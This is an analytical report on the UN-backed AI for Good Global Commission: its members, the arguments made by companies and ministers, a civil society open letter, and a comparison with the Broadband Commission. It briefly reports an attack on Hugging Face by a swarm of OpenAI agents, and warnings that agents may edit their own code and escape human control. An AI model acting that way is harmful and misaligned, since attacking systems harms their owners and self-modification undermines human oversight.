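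Everyone in the table could endorse a statement about closing the AI divide, but they would disagree about how to close it. Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan want to build large data centres and serve other countries from them. Kagame wants African countries to build and deploy AI themselves, which is hard to do with computing power rented from a distant hub, though renting is faster and cheaper. The aspiring hubs also compete with one another and with African governments for the same investors and chips. If the commission starts to arrange joint commitments, it will have to decide where the money goes, and the July statements are too general to guide that decision.

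The ministers also mean different things by trust. Teo treats trust largely as a condition for adopting AI, and good testing as the way to build it. Theofelus is concerned with people whom AI can hurt whether or not they choose to use it. A programme aimed only at building trust for adoption could get more people using AI and still do little about the abuse Theofelus described. Teo's position does go beyond adoption. She told the Dialogue that much about AI's risks remains unknown, and Singapore has brought researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research.

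### Does a seat bring influence?

Several governments presented membership as having already increased their influence. Nigeria's ministry wrote that Tijani's appointment reinforced the country's "growing influence in shaping the global future of AI". The Government of Kazakhstan wrote of its growing role in setting the international agenda. Kim's article on a Kazakh news site, *Kazakhstan joins the global AI elite as Zhaslan Madiyev enters UN-backed Commission*, described the commission as one of the world's most influential "decision-making tables". That is wrong, because the commission has no power to make decisions for others.

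The commission promises its members a yearly meeting with the heads of Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, which few ministers from countries the size of Namibia could otherwise expect. Kagame is co-chair, and the members include ministers from Namibia, Nigeria and Togo as well as a commissioner of the African Union. Munga counts the African members as the largest group of policymakers on the commission. They will be hard to ignore if they agree on a few requests before the meetings.

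So far, little suggests that the presidents and ministers have changed the commission's programme, which was public before the members first met. One of its three focus areas is access to AI, which suits developing countries, but the ITU had worked on access for decades and would probably have included it anyway.

Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's data centre capacity, and only 5 per cent of its AI specialists can get the computing power they need, according to Munga. African governments have already agreed on a remedy, a 60-billion-dollar Africa AI Fund, but it has yet to start. They identified the problem and an answer without the commission's help, and now they need investors. The clearest evidence of influence would be if a company on the commission invested in something these governments had asked for.

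The gain also goes only to those who were invited. RCC's *Kazakhstan's Deputy Prime Minister and AI Minister Joins ITU's AI for Good* (2026) calls Madiyev the commission's sole representative of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics that Estonia never joined. But he was invited by the ITU rather than elected by neighbouring countries, so he has no evident duty to argue for Tajikistan's needs as well as for a data centre in Kazakhstan.

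Small states have more formal power in other parts of the UN. El Salvador and Estonia supplied the co-chairs of the first Global Dialogue (United Nations, 2026). The Forum of Small States, which Singapore convenes, has about 108 members (Teo, 2026, *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*), more than half of the UN's 193. In the ITU, Tijani became chair of the 2026 Council in April (Godfrey, 2026, *Nigeria strengthens global tech voice as Tijani emerges ITU Council chair*). The chair helps oversee the agency's policy and finances, so this post may well give Nigeria more say over the ITU's work than its seat on the commission does. Tijani was also a candidate for Deputy Secretary-General (Bogdan-Martin, 2026, *Candidacy for the Post of Deputy Secretary-General*), but the job went to Adel Darwish in November.

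On the summit's stage, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then President of the UN General Assembly, how the UN could give the Global South real power over AI's rules instead of "a performative seat at the table". She was doubtful, replying that the UN is always the sum of its 193 members and that agreement among them is "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker. She added that, with AI capability in the hands of a few states, "We would never be able to build this again", apparently meaning the UN.

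Baerbock's answer helps the case for a small body of willing members, which can start work without waiting for 193 governments. But the commission avoids the problem of agreement only by deciding nothing that would require it. Baerbock may also have been slightly too pessimistic, because the same 193 members had set up the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel without a vote. They can agree to talk and to study, but binding rules are harder to agree on, and the commission offers small states no way around that difficulty.

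Baerbock's second reservation was about AI as a remedy for poverty. In an interview at the summit, she argued that even the best AI tools will not reach the people who most need them without reliable internet, telecommunications and basic devices (GZERO Media, 2026). She also wanted governments and companies to respect international humanitarian law as they spread the technology. Kagame had said that connectivity was no longer the end goal, but people who lack it still need it first. A commission that moves on to AI too quickly could leave them further behind.

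A small state may be able to do most in technical standards. Stokel-Walker found that Chinese companies and institutions were prominent in the summit's standards programme, where a state-backed Chinese academy led work on how to evaluate AI models. China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, opened a session there by calling for openness and a jointly built global industry. Those who write such tests help decide what counts as safe. Influence in standards bodies goes to those who send engineers year after year, which costs far less than a data centre but more than most poor countries now spend on standards work. Singapore's work with ISO and IEC, which it began without the commission, shows that a country of six million people can take part.

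## What the ITU and the companies argued

The ITU and the companies defended the commission's unusual mix of members by arguing that no government or company can spread AI's benefits alone, so the people who build the technology should meet with the people who govern. Nearly all of this case comes from Benioff and Bogdan-Martin. The main accounts of the launch do not quote most of the other executives.

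### Benioff on trust

In the launch announcement that Salesforce published, Benioff said that AI's promise depends on economic opportunity and on "the foundation of trust that is required for our shared success". Carey takes him to mean that AI has no economic value without trust, and notes that Benioff has talked this way about Salesforce's own products for years.

To build that trust, Benioff wanted a group that brings together people who build AI, deploy it, shape policy and "represent communities". He told Axios that the first meeting would focus on areas where such a group was "uniquely positioned to act together". That mix makes sense for many projects. For example, a country that wants AI to help read X-rays in rural clinics needs a developer with a suitable model, an operator to connect the clinics, a ministry to decide what the tool may do and someone who knows whether patients will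 accept it. The commission's list includes plenty of people from the first three groups, but far fewer who represent communities.

At the public launch, Benioff played down the commission's power. "This is not a regulatory body," he said, according to KT Press. "This is a conversation." He wanted governments, businesses and researchers to face hard questions before AI advanced beyond the public's understanding of it. Kagame, his co-chair, said the objective was not just to have a conversation. Benioff may have been reassuring anyone who feared new rules, while Kagame was telling members to produce something. Still, a frank discussion once a year would fit Benioff's description but fall short of what Kagame asked for.

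Benioff went further in September, in an interview about the AI industry. *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry* (Herrera, 2026) reports that he compared AI's current problems to the early mistakes of social media and said companies must answer for their products "before people are hurt". He added that only the companies know what is going on in their labs, so they must hold themselves responsible for safety. He declined to say whether governments should regulate them. Instead, he pointed to product liability law, under which a car manufacturer pays if a vehicle malfunctions, and proposed a public ranking of companies by their ethical standards.

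Benioff's remark about the labs is a good reason to have AI companies on the commission, since ministers cannot ask useful questions about systems they know nothing about. It is an equally good reason to let outsiders inspect the labs, which he did not suggest. The car comparison also supports more regulation than he endorsed, because car makers can be sued and must also meet government safety standards, which apply before anyone is hurt.

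### Bogdan-Martin on keeping people in control

Bogdan-Martin argued for partnership in the launch announcement, saying, "No organization can single-handedly put AI at the service of all humanity". At the launch event, she said the commission aimed "not simply to advance AI adoption" but also to expand opportunity and strengthen trust.

In her keynote on 8 July, Bogdan-Martin focused on the word "agency". AI agents increasingly act for people, she said, but agency in the full sense includes judgement and moral responsibility, which she reserved for humans. She said people must keep the power to "decide whether, when, and how AI acts on our behalf". She was more open about the dangers than the commission is in its own texts. She said agents may soon edit their own code and build other agents with little human oversight, and that some people warn the next AI system could be the last one humans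 can control. She did not say whether she agreed with them. In September, Benioff dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity.

She also said that technology has agency only when humans decide to give it. That is true of humanity as a whole, but much less true of individuals. If a bank hands its loan decisions to an AI agent, its customers have not made that choice. Two examples from the keynote show how much depends on other people's choices.

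The first is about access. If a woman late in pregnancy asks a popular chatbot in English about her swollen legs, it will probably warn her about pre-eclampsia, a complication that kills more than 70,000 mothers a year. A woman who asks the same question in Kiswahili, one of the most widely spoken African languages, might get a different answer, or even be told not to worry, because AI systems often do worse in languages that are scarce in their training data.

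Bogdan-Martin presented this as a hypothetical and cited no test of that question. The example is still useful because both women are online. The second woman would not be among the 2.2 billion people the ITU usually cites as lacking internet access, though the advice she gets could kill her. She also has no way of knowing that an English speaker would have got a better answer, so she can hardly use her agency to refuse the one she received.

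Bogdan-Martin answered with the example of Israel Adegoke, a young engineer in Lagos. He built a speech recognition system that runs offline on cheap devices and tuned it for Kiswahili. His language model for health questionnaires also won a competition run by the ITU and Zindi, a platform for data science contests. The example fits her message that anyone can start somewhere. It supports the commission less well, because she did not mention help from any of its members. A separate health tool also doesn't correct the popular chatbot. Only the company that makes the chatbot can do that, and Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, which all make one, have people on the commission. These companies could test health answers in Kiswahili with local doctors and publish the results for each language, which would be a modest and practical thing for the ministers to request.

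Bogdan-Martin's second example was trust in AI agents, which already buy, sell and act for people, including in hospitals and banks, but have no phone numbers, passports or ID numbers. She said "Who are they?" is one of the most fundamental questions in AI security.

If an agent orders medicine from a pharmacy for a patient, the pharmacist needs to know whose agent it is, whether the patient authorised the order and who is liable if it is wrong. Without a reliable way to check, the pharmacy must either refuse all agents or take a risk with each one. Bogdan-Martin compared the missing system to telephone numbers and digital certificates (electronic credentials that let computers verify whom they are dealing with), both of which grew out of ITU standards. Phone numbers work because every network accepts every other network's numbers. Agent identities would likewise need rival companies to recognise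 one another's credentials, so the firms that make agents have to take part. The day after the keynote, the ITU asked its new focus group on AI agents to develop frameworks for this (ITU, 2026).

A verified identity would not make an agent safe. In July a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herrera reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the attack to Benioff on stage as a terrifying wake-up call. Verified identities might have helped Hugging Face find out sooner whose agents they were, but would not have stopped the attack.

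### What the other companies said

The launch announcement, the Axios exclusive and KT Press' report quote no company member except Benioff. The coverage only names Andy Jassy of Amazon, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Aidan Gomez of the Canadian AI developer Cohere and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The AI for Good Global Commission's short biography, *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, mentions his earlier career in journalism and at OpenAI but not why he joined the commission. The four may have explained their reasons elsewhere. Executives also join many bodies without comment, so their silence doesn't prove indifference, but it leaves the public with no promise to hold them to.

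Brad Smith of Microsoft spoke at length in Geneva, but his reported remarks are about AI policy and disaster relief and do not mention the commission. Microsoft's list of his posts includes one he co-wrote with the company's chief sustainability officer on 9 July, the day after the first meeting. None of the titles on the list refers to the commission.

Smith argued for rules. In June the US Commerce Department had used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide over a cybersecurity risk. Smith thought Washington was right to act but had only one tool for doing so. In *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, he told Nolan (2026) that the result was "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and said, "Without rules, businesses can't plan."

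Smith asked for clearer rules in July, and Benioff would not say in September whether governments should regulate at all. Other members' companies disagree about the speed of AI development. Herrera reports that at Salesforce's conference that month, Huang said speed and safety can go together, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted developers to pace their most advanced models. Ministers will therefore hear several industry views from the commission rather than one.

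### What companies bring and what they gain

Companies can act without waiting for a treaty. Tomas Lamanauskas, then the ITU's deputy head, told a summit panel that binding global rules for AI are essentially unachievable in the current political climate. According to Stokel-Walker, he thought the remaining options were national rules applied globally and company policies that reach users wherever they live. If he is right, companies already set many of the terms on which people in Namibia or Togo use AI, which gives those countries' ministers good reason to want to meet with the companies.

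The companies also have money. At an AI summit in India in February, Smith said Microsoft was on track to spend 50 billion dollars by the end of the decade to bring AI to the global South, with India among the largest destinations, Business Today (2026) reported. That is nearly as much as the planned Africa AI Fund. The plan shows what a company can contribute, but Microsoft made it months before the commission existed, so it is not evidence of what the commission can add.

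Disaster response was the most concrete contribution any company member described in Geneva. In an interview produced in partnership with Microsoft, Smith told GZERO Media that AI can combine predictive models, satellite images and public data to find vulnerable communities before a flood or an earthquake. Afterwards, it can identify damage from satellite images in a few hours, a task that often took emergency workers days. Companies and governments need each other for this work, because governments still have to supply much of the data and send the rescuers.

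The same projects also open markets for companies. In *AI for Good 2026*, Onoe, the ITU's standards director, counts only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI. Developing countries other than China have half the world's internet users but less than 10 per cent of its data centre capacity. The ITU sees a gap to close, and companies that sell chips or cloud services will also see potential customers.

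"We want to sell our services around the world," Smith told Nolan, but buyers need to be confident that the supply will continue. The withdrawal of Fable 5 had shaken that confidence, above all in Europe. Smith said Europeans had misread the withdrawal, because Washington had wanted the model off the market for everyone, including Americans. Benioff agreed. Hours earlier, at a fireside chat that was probably the commission's launch, he had said he felt "good" about the government's decision.

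Losing an AI service would hurt a foreign hospital even if American hospitals had lost it too. The episode also shows that the executives can offer the ministers only limited assurances. Microsoft or Anthropic can promise to keep serving Kazakhstan or Rwanda, but the US government, which has no seat on the commission, can overrule them.

Companies also stand to gain influence over norms. Carey thinks Benioff's role as co-chair suggests that business software firms want to shape AI governance from the inside. Technical standards are one way to do this. Philippe Metzger, head of the standards body IEC, told Stokel-Walker that linked international standards give a company credibility and "access to markets". The launch announcement ends with a paragraph advertising Salesforce's "trusted, unified platform" for businesses that use AI agents. If the commission makes people more willing to trust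 agents, Salesforce will probably sell more of them.

### The objection of self-interest

About a day after the news broke, the progressive American news site Common Dreams described the commission as "full of Big Tech executives" and expected scepticism or even a backlash, citing polls showing little public confidence in large technology companies. Giulio Coppi of the digital rights group Access Now complained to Stokel-Walker that the summit had spent the week "listening to what the industry say 'good' means". ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), from civil society groups and academics, welcomed the ITU's work on AI but insisted that governance "cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives".

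The conflict of interest is greatest where the commission is supposed to study its own members' businesses, especially the concentration of computing power. Several commissioners' companies could lose money if the commission called for much more intervention.

Benioff describes the commission as a conversation, which partly answers the concern about its members' interests, because a body that makes no rules cannot write them in their favour. But it can still affect which rules governments consider. Carey, who doubts the commission in other respects, points out that influence and framing at the highest level can change policy without formal power. If the commission is influential enough to be worth a president's time, its members' interests matter.

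Benioff also told the launch audience that "Technology is never good or bad" and that what matters is what people do with it. *Power, Rights and AI* (2026), an account of the week by Forus, a global network of civil society organisations, takes the opposite view. It cites Andrew Findell-Aghnatios of the Arab Reform Initiative, who argued in Geneva that technology is never neutral, because people choose the data an AI system learns from, the languages it favours and the purposes it serves. Bogdan-Martin's Kiswahili example supports him, because the pregnant woman does nothing wrong with the chatbot and the harm comes from its developers' earlier decisions. Benioff came closer to this view when he later insisted that companies answer for their products.

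There is no public record of the ITU replying to the open letter. The closest thing to a reply is a promise on the AI for Good Global Commission's website that new members will broaden its range of views. Some ITU officials do consider buyers' interests. Onoe wrote after the summit that countries need the autonomy to choose "who to buy from, who to partner with, and on what terms", which is almost exactly what Singapore's minister had asked the commission for.

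The members could have made a better defence by pointing out that they compete with one another. A cloud company that hears a rival make a self-serving claim about safety or price has good reason to challenge it in front of the ministers. But this check works only where their interests differ. All of them gain when more people use AI, so none has much reason to argue that a school or a hospital would be better off without it. The commission could at least ask members to declare their financial interests and to stay out of drafting on subjects where they have a direct stake. The UN already requires candidates for its Scientific Panel to disclose such interests, and the executives on the commission have far more money at stake than most scientists do.

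## Who has a seat and who does not

Companies hold 27 of the commission's 44 seats, more than three times as many as governments. The count comes from the list of founding members Salesforce published with the launch announcement. The list gives names and posts but does not group the members, so the grouping in the table below involves some judgement.

| Group | Seats | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Presidents | 3 | Estonia, Iceland, Rwanda |
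| Ministers | 5 | Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore, Togo |
| UN and other international bodies | 6 | ITU, UNESCO, UN Development Programme, World Intellectual Property Organization, World Trade Organization (WTO), African Union |
| Companies and investors | 27 | From Accenture to ZTE |
| Others | 3 | GSMA, The B Team, Human Technology Foundation |

The hardest member to classify is will.i.am. The office of the President of Iceland calls him a musician, but Salesforce lists him as founder and chief executive of his technology company, FYI.AI. The table follows Salesforce's list and counts him under companies. Counting him as an artist would change the totals only slightly, to 26 companies and four others.

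The three organisations in the last row are not companies, but two are close to business. The GSMA is the trade association of mobile network operators, and The B Team is a group of business leaders who campaign for more responsible companies. The third member, Father Eric Salobir, is a Catholic priest who heads the Human Technology Foundation and serves as an expert to the Holy See. He comes closest to representing civil society in the usual sense.

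Only about a quarter of the 27 companies are known for building AI models. It is the main business of Anthropic, Cohere and the Japanese start-up Sakana AI, while Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia do it alongside larger businesses. The telecoms industry has seven seats, one fewer than all the governments, held by Bharti, MTN, Orange, Reliance, Vodafone, the equipment maker ZTE and the GSMA. This is natural for a commission that grew out of a telecoms agency and wants to connect people, though operators also earn money from new connections. Many of the other companies mainly use AI, including the steelmaker ArcelorMittal, the delivery company FedEx, the staffing firm Adecco and the cheese maker Bel Group.

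The eight governments represent roughly 300 million people, under 4 per cent of the world's population, and most of those people live in Nigeria. Four of the eight are African, and the African Union and the South African operator MTN bring Africa's total to six seats. *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (Whitehead, 2026) counts two more, probably Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the Nigerian head of the WTO, and Khaled El-Enany, the Egyptian head of UNESCO. Both answer to organisations with members all over the world, so six is the better count of seats that belong to African institutions. Africa still does much better than Latin America or the Middle East, which have no government, company or regional organisation on the list.

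### Missing governments and AI developers

Neither the US nor the Chinese government is a member, as Stokel-Walker pointed out. No other G7 government has a seat, nor does India or Switzerland, although Switzerland co-convenes the summit.

American companies partly fill the gap. Twelve of the 27 are American, or thirteen counting Accenture, which is legally based in Ireland. But their executives cannot commit the US government to anything, as the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed. China has only ZTE, and none of its leading AI developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

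It is not publicly known whether the ITU invited the two governments. If they declined, better recruitment will not bring them in. If the ITU never invited them, it may have preferred a group of smaller states that could agree more easily. Either way, the commissioners can discuss how AI should spread only without the two governments that have the most control over its development.

Among the leading AI developers, OpenAI and Meta have no seat. Google DeepMind has no seat of its own, but its parent company has one through James Manyika, whose job at Google and Alphabet covers research, labs, technology and society. Brad Smith represents Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, but he does not speak for OpenAI.

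OpenAI's absence will matter most if the commissioners discuss the safety of AI agents, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Meta's absence is less of a problem, because the commission may find it easier to draw its planned lessons from social media without the owner of Facebook and Instagram present.

### The open letter

The complaint that attracted the most support was about the lack of civil society and academic members. A group of organisations and individuals wrote to Doreen Bogdan-Martin about it during the week of the first meeting. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), one of the signatories, announced the letter on 9 July. ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026) puts the number of signatories at over 45. The letter lists 37 organisations and 11 individuals, although the Chilean group Amaranta seems to appear twice.

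The letter's signatories include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, the Committee to Protect Journalists, and David Kaye, a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression. More than half of the organisations that signed are based in Africa, Asia, Latin America or the Arab world, so the complaint is shared beyond well-funded groups in rich countries. At least six are from Latin America, which has no seat. African rights groups also signed, even though Africa is well represented among the governments.

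The signatories welcome the commission and the ITU's work on AI, but they are worried by the "apparent absence" of any real voice for civil society and academics, both among the commissioners and in how the commission is run. They later refer to civil society's "limited presence", which is more accurate because Salobir's foundation and The B Team are independent of government and are not companies. But no human rights group, trade union, consumer organisation or university has a seat. Alar Karis is a former university rector, but he joined as a president.

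According to the signatories, the world recognised at WSIS that governments and companies could not deal with digital policy alone. This became the multistakeholder model of internet governance, in which governments, companies, technical experts, academics and civil society each contribute their own expertise and legitimacy. The ITU has helped to look after that legacy for more than twenty years, so the signatories find the commission's membership "difficult to reconcile" with principles the ITU has promoted.

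This shows that the ITU is being inconsistent, but not that it has broken a rule. The WSIS tradition developed around the internet, and the signatories do not claim that it requires the ITU to choose an advisory body's members in a particular way. The ITU can hardly call the comparison unfair, however, because the Commission describes itself on its website as "a high-level multistakeholder group".

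The signatories say that word involves more than the number of seats each group gets. They cite NetMundial, a 2014 conference on internet governance in São Paulo, whose principles call for meaningful and accountable participation by all groups. In practice, people with different interests should be able to deliberate openly, challenge one another's assumptions and deal with their disagreements transparently. The signatories believe that decisions reached this way last longer and have more legitimacy.

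Giving one campaigner a seat at a yearly meeting of presidents and chief executives would not meet this demanding standard. Even ten would not be enough if the commission kept publishing as little about its discussions as it did in July.

According to the letter, civil society and academics would contribute knowledge of how AI affects people's rights. The signatories mention children, privacy, free expression, discrimination, work, the environment and consumer protection, among other subjects. They say such groups have often linked international policymakers with the communities that a technology affects most. To support involving people from outside science and technology, they cite a recommendation on open science from UNESCO, whose head is a commissioner.

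The published list supports them, at least on work. It includes the head of Adecco, who will be able to tell the commission how employers expect to use AI, but no trade unionist to describe how AI affects the people Adecco places. The ministers could raise the subject, since workers are among their voters, but they also want investment from the companies represented on the commission.

The letter contrasts the commission with the Global Dialogue. The signatories thank the Dialogue's organisers for including them, and say that elsewhere they are too often invited to observe, or to comment once the priorities are fixed. The commission fits this description, since it published its three focus areas before its first meeting.

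ECNL and the other signatories make two requests:

- The ITU should give civil society and academics meaningful, independent participation in the commission itself, along with permanent channels through which they can advise it.
- It should explain the commission's role in relation to the Global Dialogue, the Scientific Panel and other UN initiatives, so that outside groups know where to put their effort.

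They also offered to meet Bogdan-Martin in Geneva that week.

The second request, which the commission has yet to meet, would cost the ITU very little.

The first is harder, and the signatories do not suggest how many seats civil society should have or who should fill them. If the ITU chooses, it may pick the groups least likely to object, which is presumably why the signatories ask for independent participation. Letting civil society networks nominate their own candidates would help. These organisations were not elected to speak for the public, but neither were the 27 business members, who also have other ways of getting a minister's attention.

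### Livingstone and Access Now

The signatories warn that AI governance without them will be less trusted and less effective, but they give no example. One of them, Sonia Livingstone, is a professor at the London School of Economics who specialises in children's safety. Her reason, she told Stokel-Walker, is that groups working on the ground, often with marginalised people or in extreme conditions, are the "quickest to hear the voices" of those whom AI affects or harms. She acknowledged that governments were probably doing their best.

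This practical argument is the strongest one for changing the membership. Bogdan-Martin's own example of the pregnant woman who asks a chatbot for advice in Kiswahili illustrates it. The developer may not notice a bad answer, and the health ministry may hear of it only after many women have received it. A local women's health group could hear about it within days. The group could be useful without a seat on the commission, but someone on the commission would have to be ready to listen when it called.

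None of the 44 represents a children's rights organisation either, although one of the commission's questions is about children's reliance on generative AI. Two of the letter's signatories, the 5Rights Foundation and Mtoto News in Kenya, work on children's issues. UNESCO's expertise in education could fill part of the gap.

Access Now did not sign the letter, and its criticism goes further. Franco Giandana Gigena, one of its policy analysts, spoke in the Global Dialogue's human rights session on 7 July, the day before the commission met. In Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2026), he called for binding legal standards on digital surveillance and AI, and for a halt to AI tools that help anyone violate human rights law or the laws of war. He also objected to a model of AI development "being pushed by a handful of companies" that put speed before everything else. He said that people need access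 to AI, but that agency matters more.

Bogdan-Martin built her keynote around the same word a day later, but she meant people's control over AI agents. Giandana Gigena wanted poorer countries to be able to develop their own technical capacity so that they could stop depending on expertise held elsewhere. Kagame would probably agree with much of that, but few of the companies on the commission have an obvious reason to.

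Access Now held a counter-event on 15 July, a week after the first meeting. Access Now's *Not AI for Good* lists a single one-hour session, though Stokel-Walker had described the event beforehand as a summit. The speakers included Giulio Coppi, whose complaint about the industry's definition of "good" had appeared in Stokel-Walker's article; Abeba Birhane, who runs an AI accountability laboratory; and Luxembourg's ambassador for cybersecurity and digitalisation. They met to examine AI's "overhyped role" in solving old problems and the UN's partnerships with technology companies that Access Now links to human rights abuses and armed conflict.

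The open letter takes those partnerships as given and asks for a place in them. Access Now doubts that the UN should have them in their present form, and adding civil society members would not resolve that doubt. It might even make the problem worse in Access Now's view, because the companies could then point to the rights groups taking part. Coppi criticized only the summit, and credited the Global Dialogue with sounding the alarm about AI's humanitarian risks.

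### Where civil society did take part

Civil society was represented in Geneva that week. The ITU named it among the groups that the summit and the WSIS Forum had brought together. Raman Jit Singh Chima, global programme director of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), gave a keynote on 7 July during the high-level governmental part of the Dialogue, according to APC (2026). APC is a network of digital rights groups that signed the letter.

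Some groups also organised their own discussions. Forus reported that an alliance called CADE ran a session on the sidelines of the summit, where trade unionists, lawyers, technologists and policymakers used realistic scenarios to test ways of regulating AI. Two signatories of the open letter, the Women of Uganda Network and an African centre for AI ethics, were partners in it.

The ITU could therefore argue that civil society already has the Dialogue, the WSIS Forum and the summit, while the commission is meant to bring together people who can commit money, infrastructure or a government's support. A rights group can commit none of these, and a body that gave every interest a seat would soon be too large for a real conversation. The commission also makes no rules, so it cannot impose anything on those it leaves out.

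This argument has some merit, but the list of members weakens it. With 44 seats, the commission is already too large for much discussion, and the ITU gave seats to a cheesemaker and two investment firms. They may well have useful things to say about AI, but it is hard to see why they are more essential than a children's charity or a trade union. If the commission succeeds in directing investment, its choices will affect people who had no say in them, whether or not it can make rules.

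The other events also offered a different kind of participation. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examines the world AI summits that began at Bletchley in Britain and had by then reached New Delhi. It reports a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak but largely keep it out of setting agendas and making decisions. In New Delhi, for example, civil society groups ran accredited sessions in the main programme but could not attend on the day the Prime Minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives.

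The article appeared in April, before the ITU's new commission existed, so it was not written with that body in mind. But it is not independent confirmation of the letter, because the organisations behind the work it describes, the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, both signed the letter three months later.

Forus argues that organisations in the global South need sustained investment as well as invitations to meetings, because taking part requires expertise, staff and money. A seat on the commission would be worth much less to a Nepali rights group than to Microsoft, which can pay people to prepare for it all year. If the ITU invites smaller groups, it should offer to cover their costs.

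### New commissioners and no public reply

The AI for Good Global Commission made two changes to its website over the summer, both relevant to the complaint. One removed civil society from the groups the commission says it brings together. This made the description more accurate, but the signatories had asked for different members.

The other change, the promise of new commissioners, looks more hopeful. They are to widen the range of "stakeholder perspectives", which could well mean civil society. The ITU added the promise after 30 June and no later than 9 July, the day ECNL announced the letter, so the dates do not show whether the promise was a response to it. The ITU may have planned to expand the commission all along, or it may have reacted to earlier criticism in private, or to the letter itself if the signatories had sent it a few days before ECNL announced it.

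The ITU does not appear to have answered the letter publicly, and it is not known whether Bogdan-Martin met any of the signatories. The commission also does not appear to have announced any new members.

Some of the signatories have since turned to broader campaigns. On 2 October, MAP-AI, a project run by the Global Network Initiative and the Delhi centre, published an open letter calling for human rights to be at the centre of AI governance. Eighty organisations and experts backed it. Bogdan-Martin won her second term in November, so she will probably still have a large say in who joins the commission.

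## Whether a body without powers can deliver

The AI for Good Global Commission is too new to judge by its results, but its predecessor, the Broadband Commission, operated for fifteen years. Like the new commission, it had a mix of politicians and executives, no authority, and Paul Kagame as a co-chair. It clearly met only one of the seven targets it set for 2025. Billions of people came online during its lifetime, but neither fact shows how much difference it made.

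### How the Broadband Commission worked

The ITU and UNESCO founded the Broadband Commission in May 2010. Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, had called for more effort on the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's anti-poverty targets for 2015, according to Geneva Internet Platform's *Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development*. ITU (2010) announced some 30 members, with Kagame and the Mexican businessman Carlos Slim Helú as co-chairs. The members included the head of the US communications regulator and the academic economist Jeffrey Sachs (Intellectual Property Watch 2010). The new commission has neither an American official nor an academic. By 2025 the Broadband Commission's members included Beeban Kidron of the 5Rights Foundation, one of the groups that signed July's open letter.

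Its members held their first meeting in private, in Geneva on 11 July 2010. They were already due to report to Ban in New York on 19 September (ITU, 2010). The AI commission's first meeting produced a one-sentence call for action but no known deadline.

After that, the Broadband Commission published a yearly report, *The State of Broadband*, on internet access, prices and use. The commission says more than 170 people served on it over the years and 36 working groups studied particular problems. It issued more than 70 recommendations and relied on its members to promote them. A government that ignored the advice might look bad in the next report, but it faced no penalty.

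In 2018 the Broadband Commission adopted seven targets for 2025, which it called "ambitious yet achievable". ISPreview's *ITU and UNESCO See Steady Progress on Global Broadband Targets* (2018) described them as "soft political targets".

### Seven targets and their results

ITU and UNESCO's *State of Broadband Advocacy Targets* (2025) concluded, half a year before the deadline, that the targets "have not yet been achieved". The table also includes later figures on prices, from ITU's *Internet access prices continue to fall* (2025), and on internet use, from ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025).

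| Target for 2025 | Latest figures for the target period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A funded broadband plan or equivalent policy in every country | 167 countries had a plan in 2024, down from 170 in 2022 | Missed |
| Basic broadband for less than 2 per cent of average income in developing countries | About four in ten low- and middle-income economies met this for mobile or fixed service | Missed |
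| 75 per cent of the world online, 65 per cent in low- and middle-income countries, 35 per cent in the least developed countries | 74 per cent, probably about 70 per cent, and 34 per cent | Two narrow misses, one probably met |
| Basic digital skills for 60 per cent of young people and adults | No more than 39 countries had data on any one type of skill | Unknown |
| 40 per cent of people using digital financial services | 64 per cent of people aged 15 and over made or received digital payments in 2021 | Met |
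| Half as many small businesses offline as in 2018, as a share of the total | Very little data outside rich countries | Unknown |
| Equality between women and men on all the other targets | 70 per cent of men and 65 per cent of women were online in 2024 | Missed |

The 70 per cent figure is an estimate. If 74 per cent of the world's people and 94 per cent of those in high-income countries are online, and about one person in six lives in a high-income country, then about 70 per cent of people elsewhere must be online. ITU and UNESCO give 54 per cent for 2024, but that is too low to fit their own world total and probably covers only lower-middle-income countries.

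The narrow misses mean little, because the estimates have been revised by more than a percentage point. The ITU and UNESCO estimated that 2.6 billion people were offline in 2024. The ITU later revised that to 2.3 billion, a bigger change than the real growth in internet users in 2025, which was about 240 million. In the least developed countries, the ITU and UNESCO had put internet use at 35 per cent in 2024, which would have met the target a year early.

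The missed targets on price and equality are more serious. In the least developed countries, the number of women online for every 100 men online fell from 74 in 2019 to 70 in 2024, after adjusting for population. The results on skills and small businesses are unknown because the Broadband Commission set targets that it had no good way to measure. The AI commission risks the same problem, because trust in AI will be harder to measure than either.

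### Would people have gone online anyway?

Throughout July, the ITU and the commission said that 2.2 billion people were offline, which was an estimate for 2025. On 3 November, ITU (2026) lowered that estimate to 2.1 billion and put the 2026 figure at 2 billion. It estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, are online in 2026, so the Broadband Commission's global target was reached about a year late.

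Internet use was growing quickly before the Broadband Commission existed. It rose from 15.6 per cent of the world's population in 2005 to 22.8 per cent in 2008, according to ITU figures in Mr Branding's *Digital Growth Continues but Leaves the Poorest Far Behind* (2025). That is 2.4 percentage points a year, compared with about 3 from 2008 to 2025. The Broadband Commission might have contributed to the slight acceleration, but smartphones also became common in those years, and operators built mobile networks because customers paid for them.

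Isolating its influence would require comparing countries that followed its advice with similar countries that didn't, or finding decisions that ministers and companies would not have made without it. Its own review of the targets makes no such comparison. Even the target it met is weak evidence of its influence, since the pandemic pushed many people towards digital payments.

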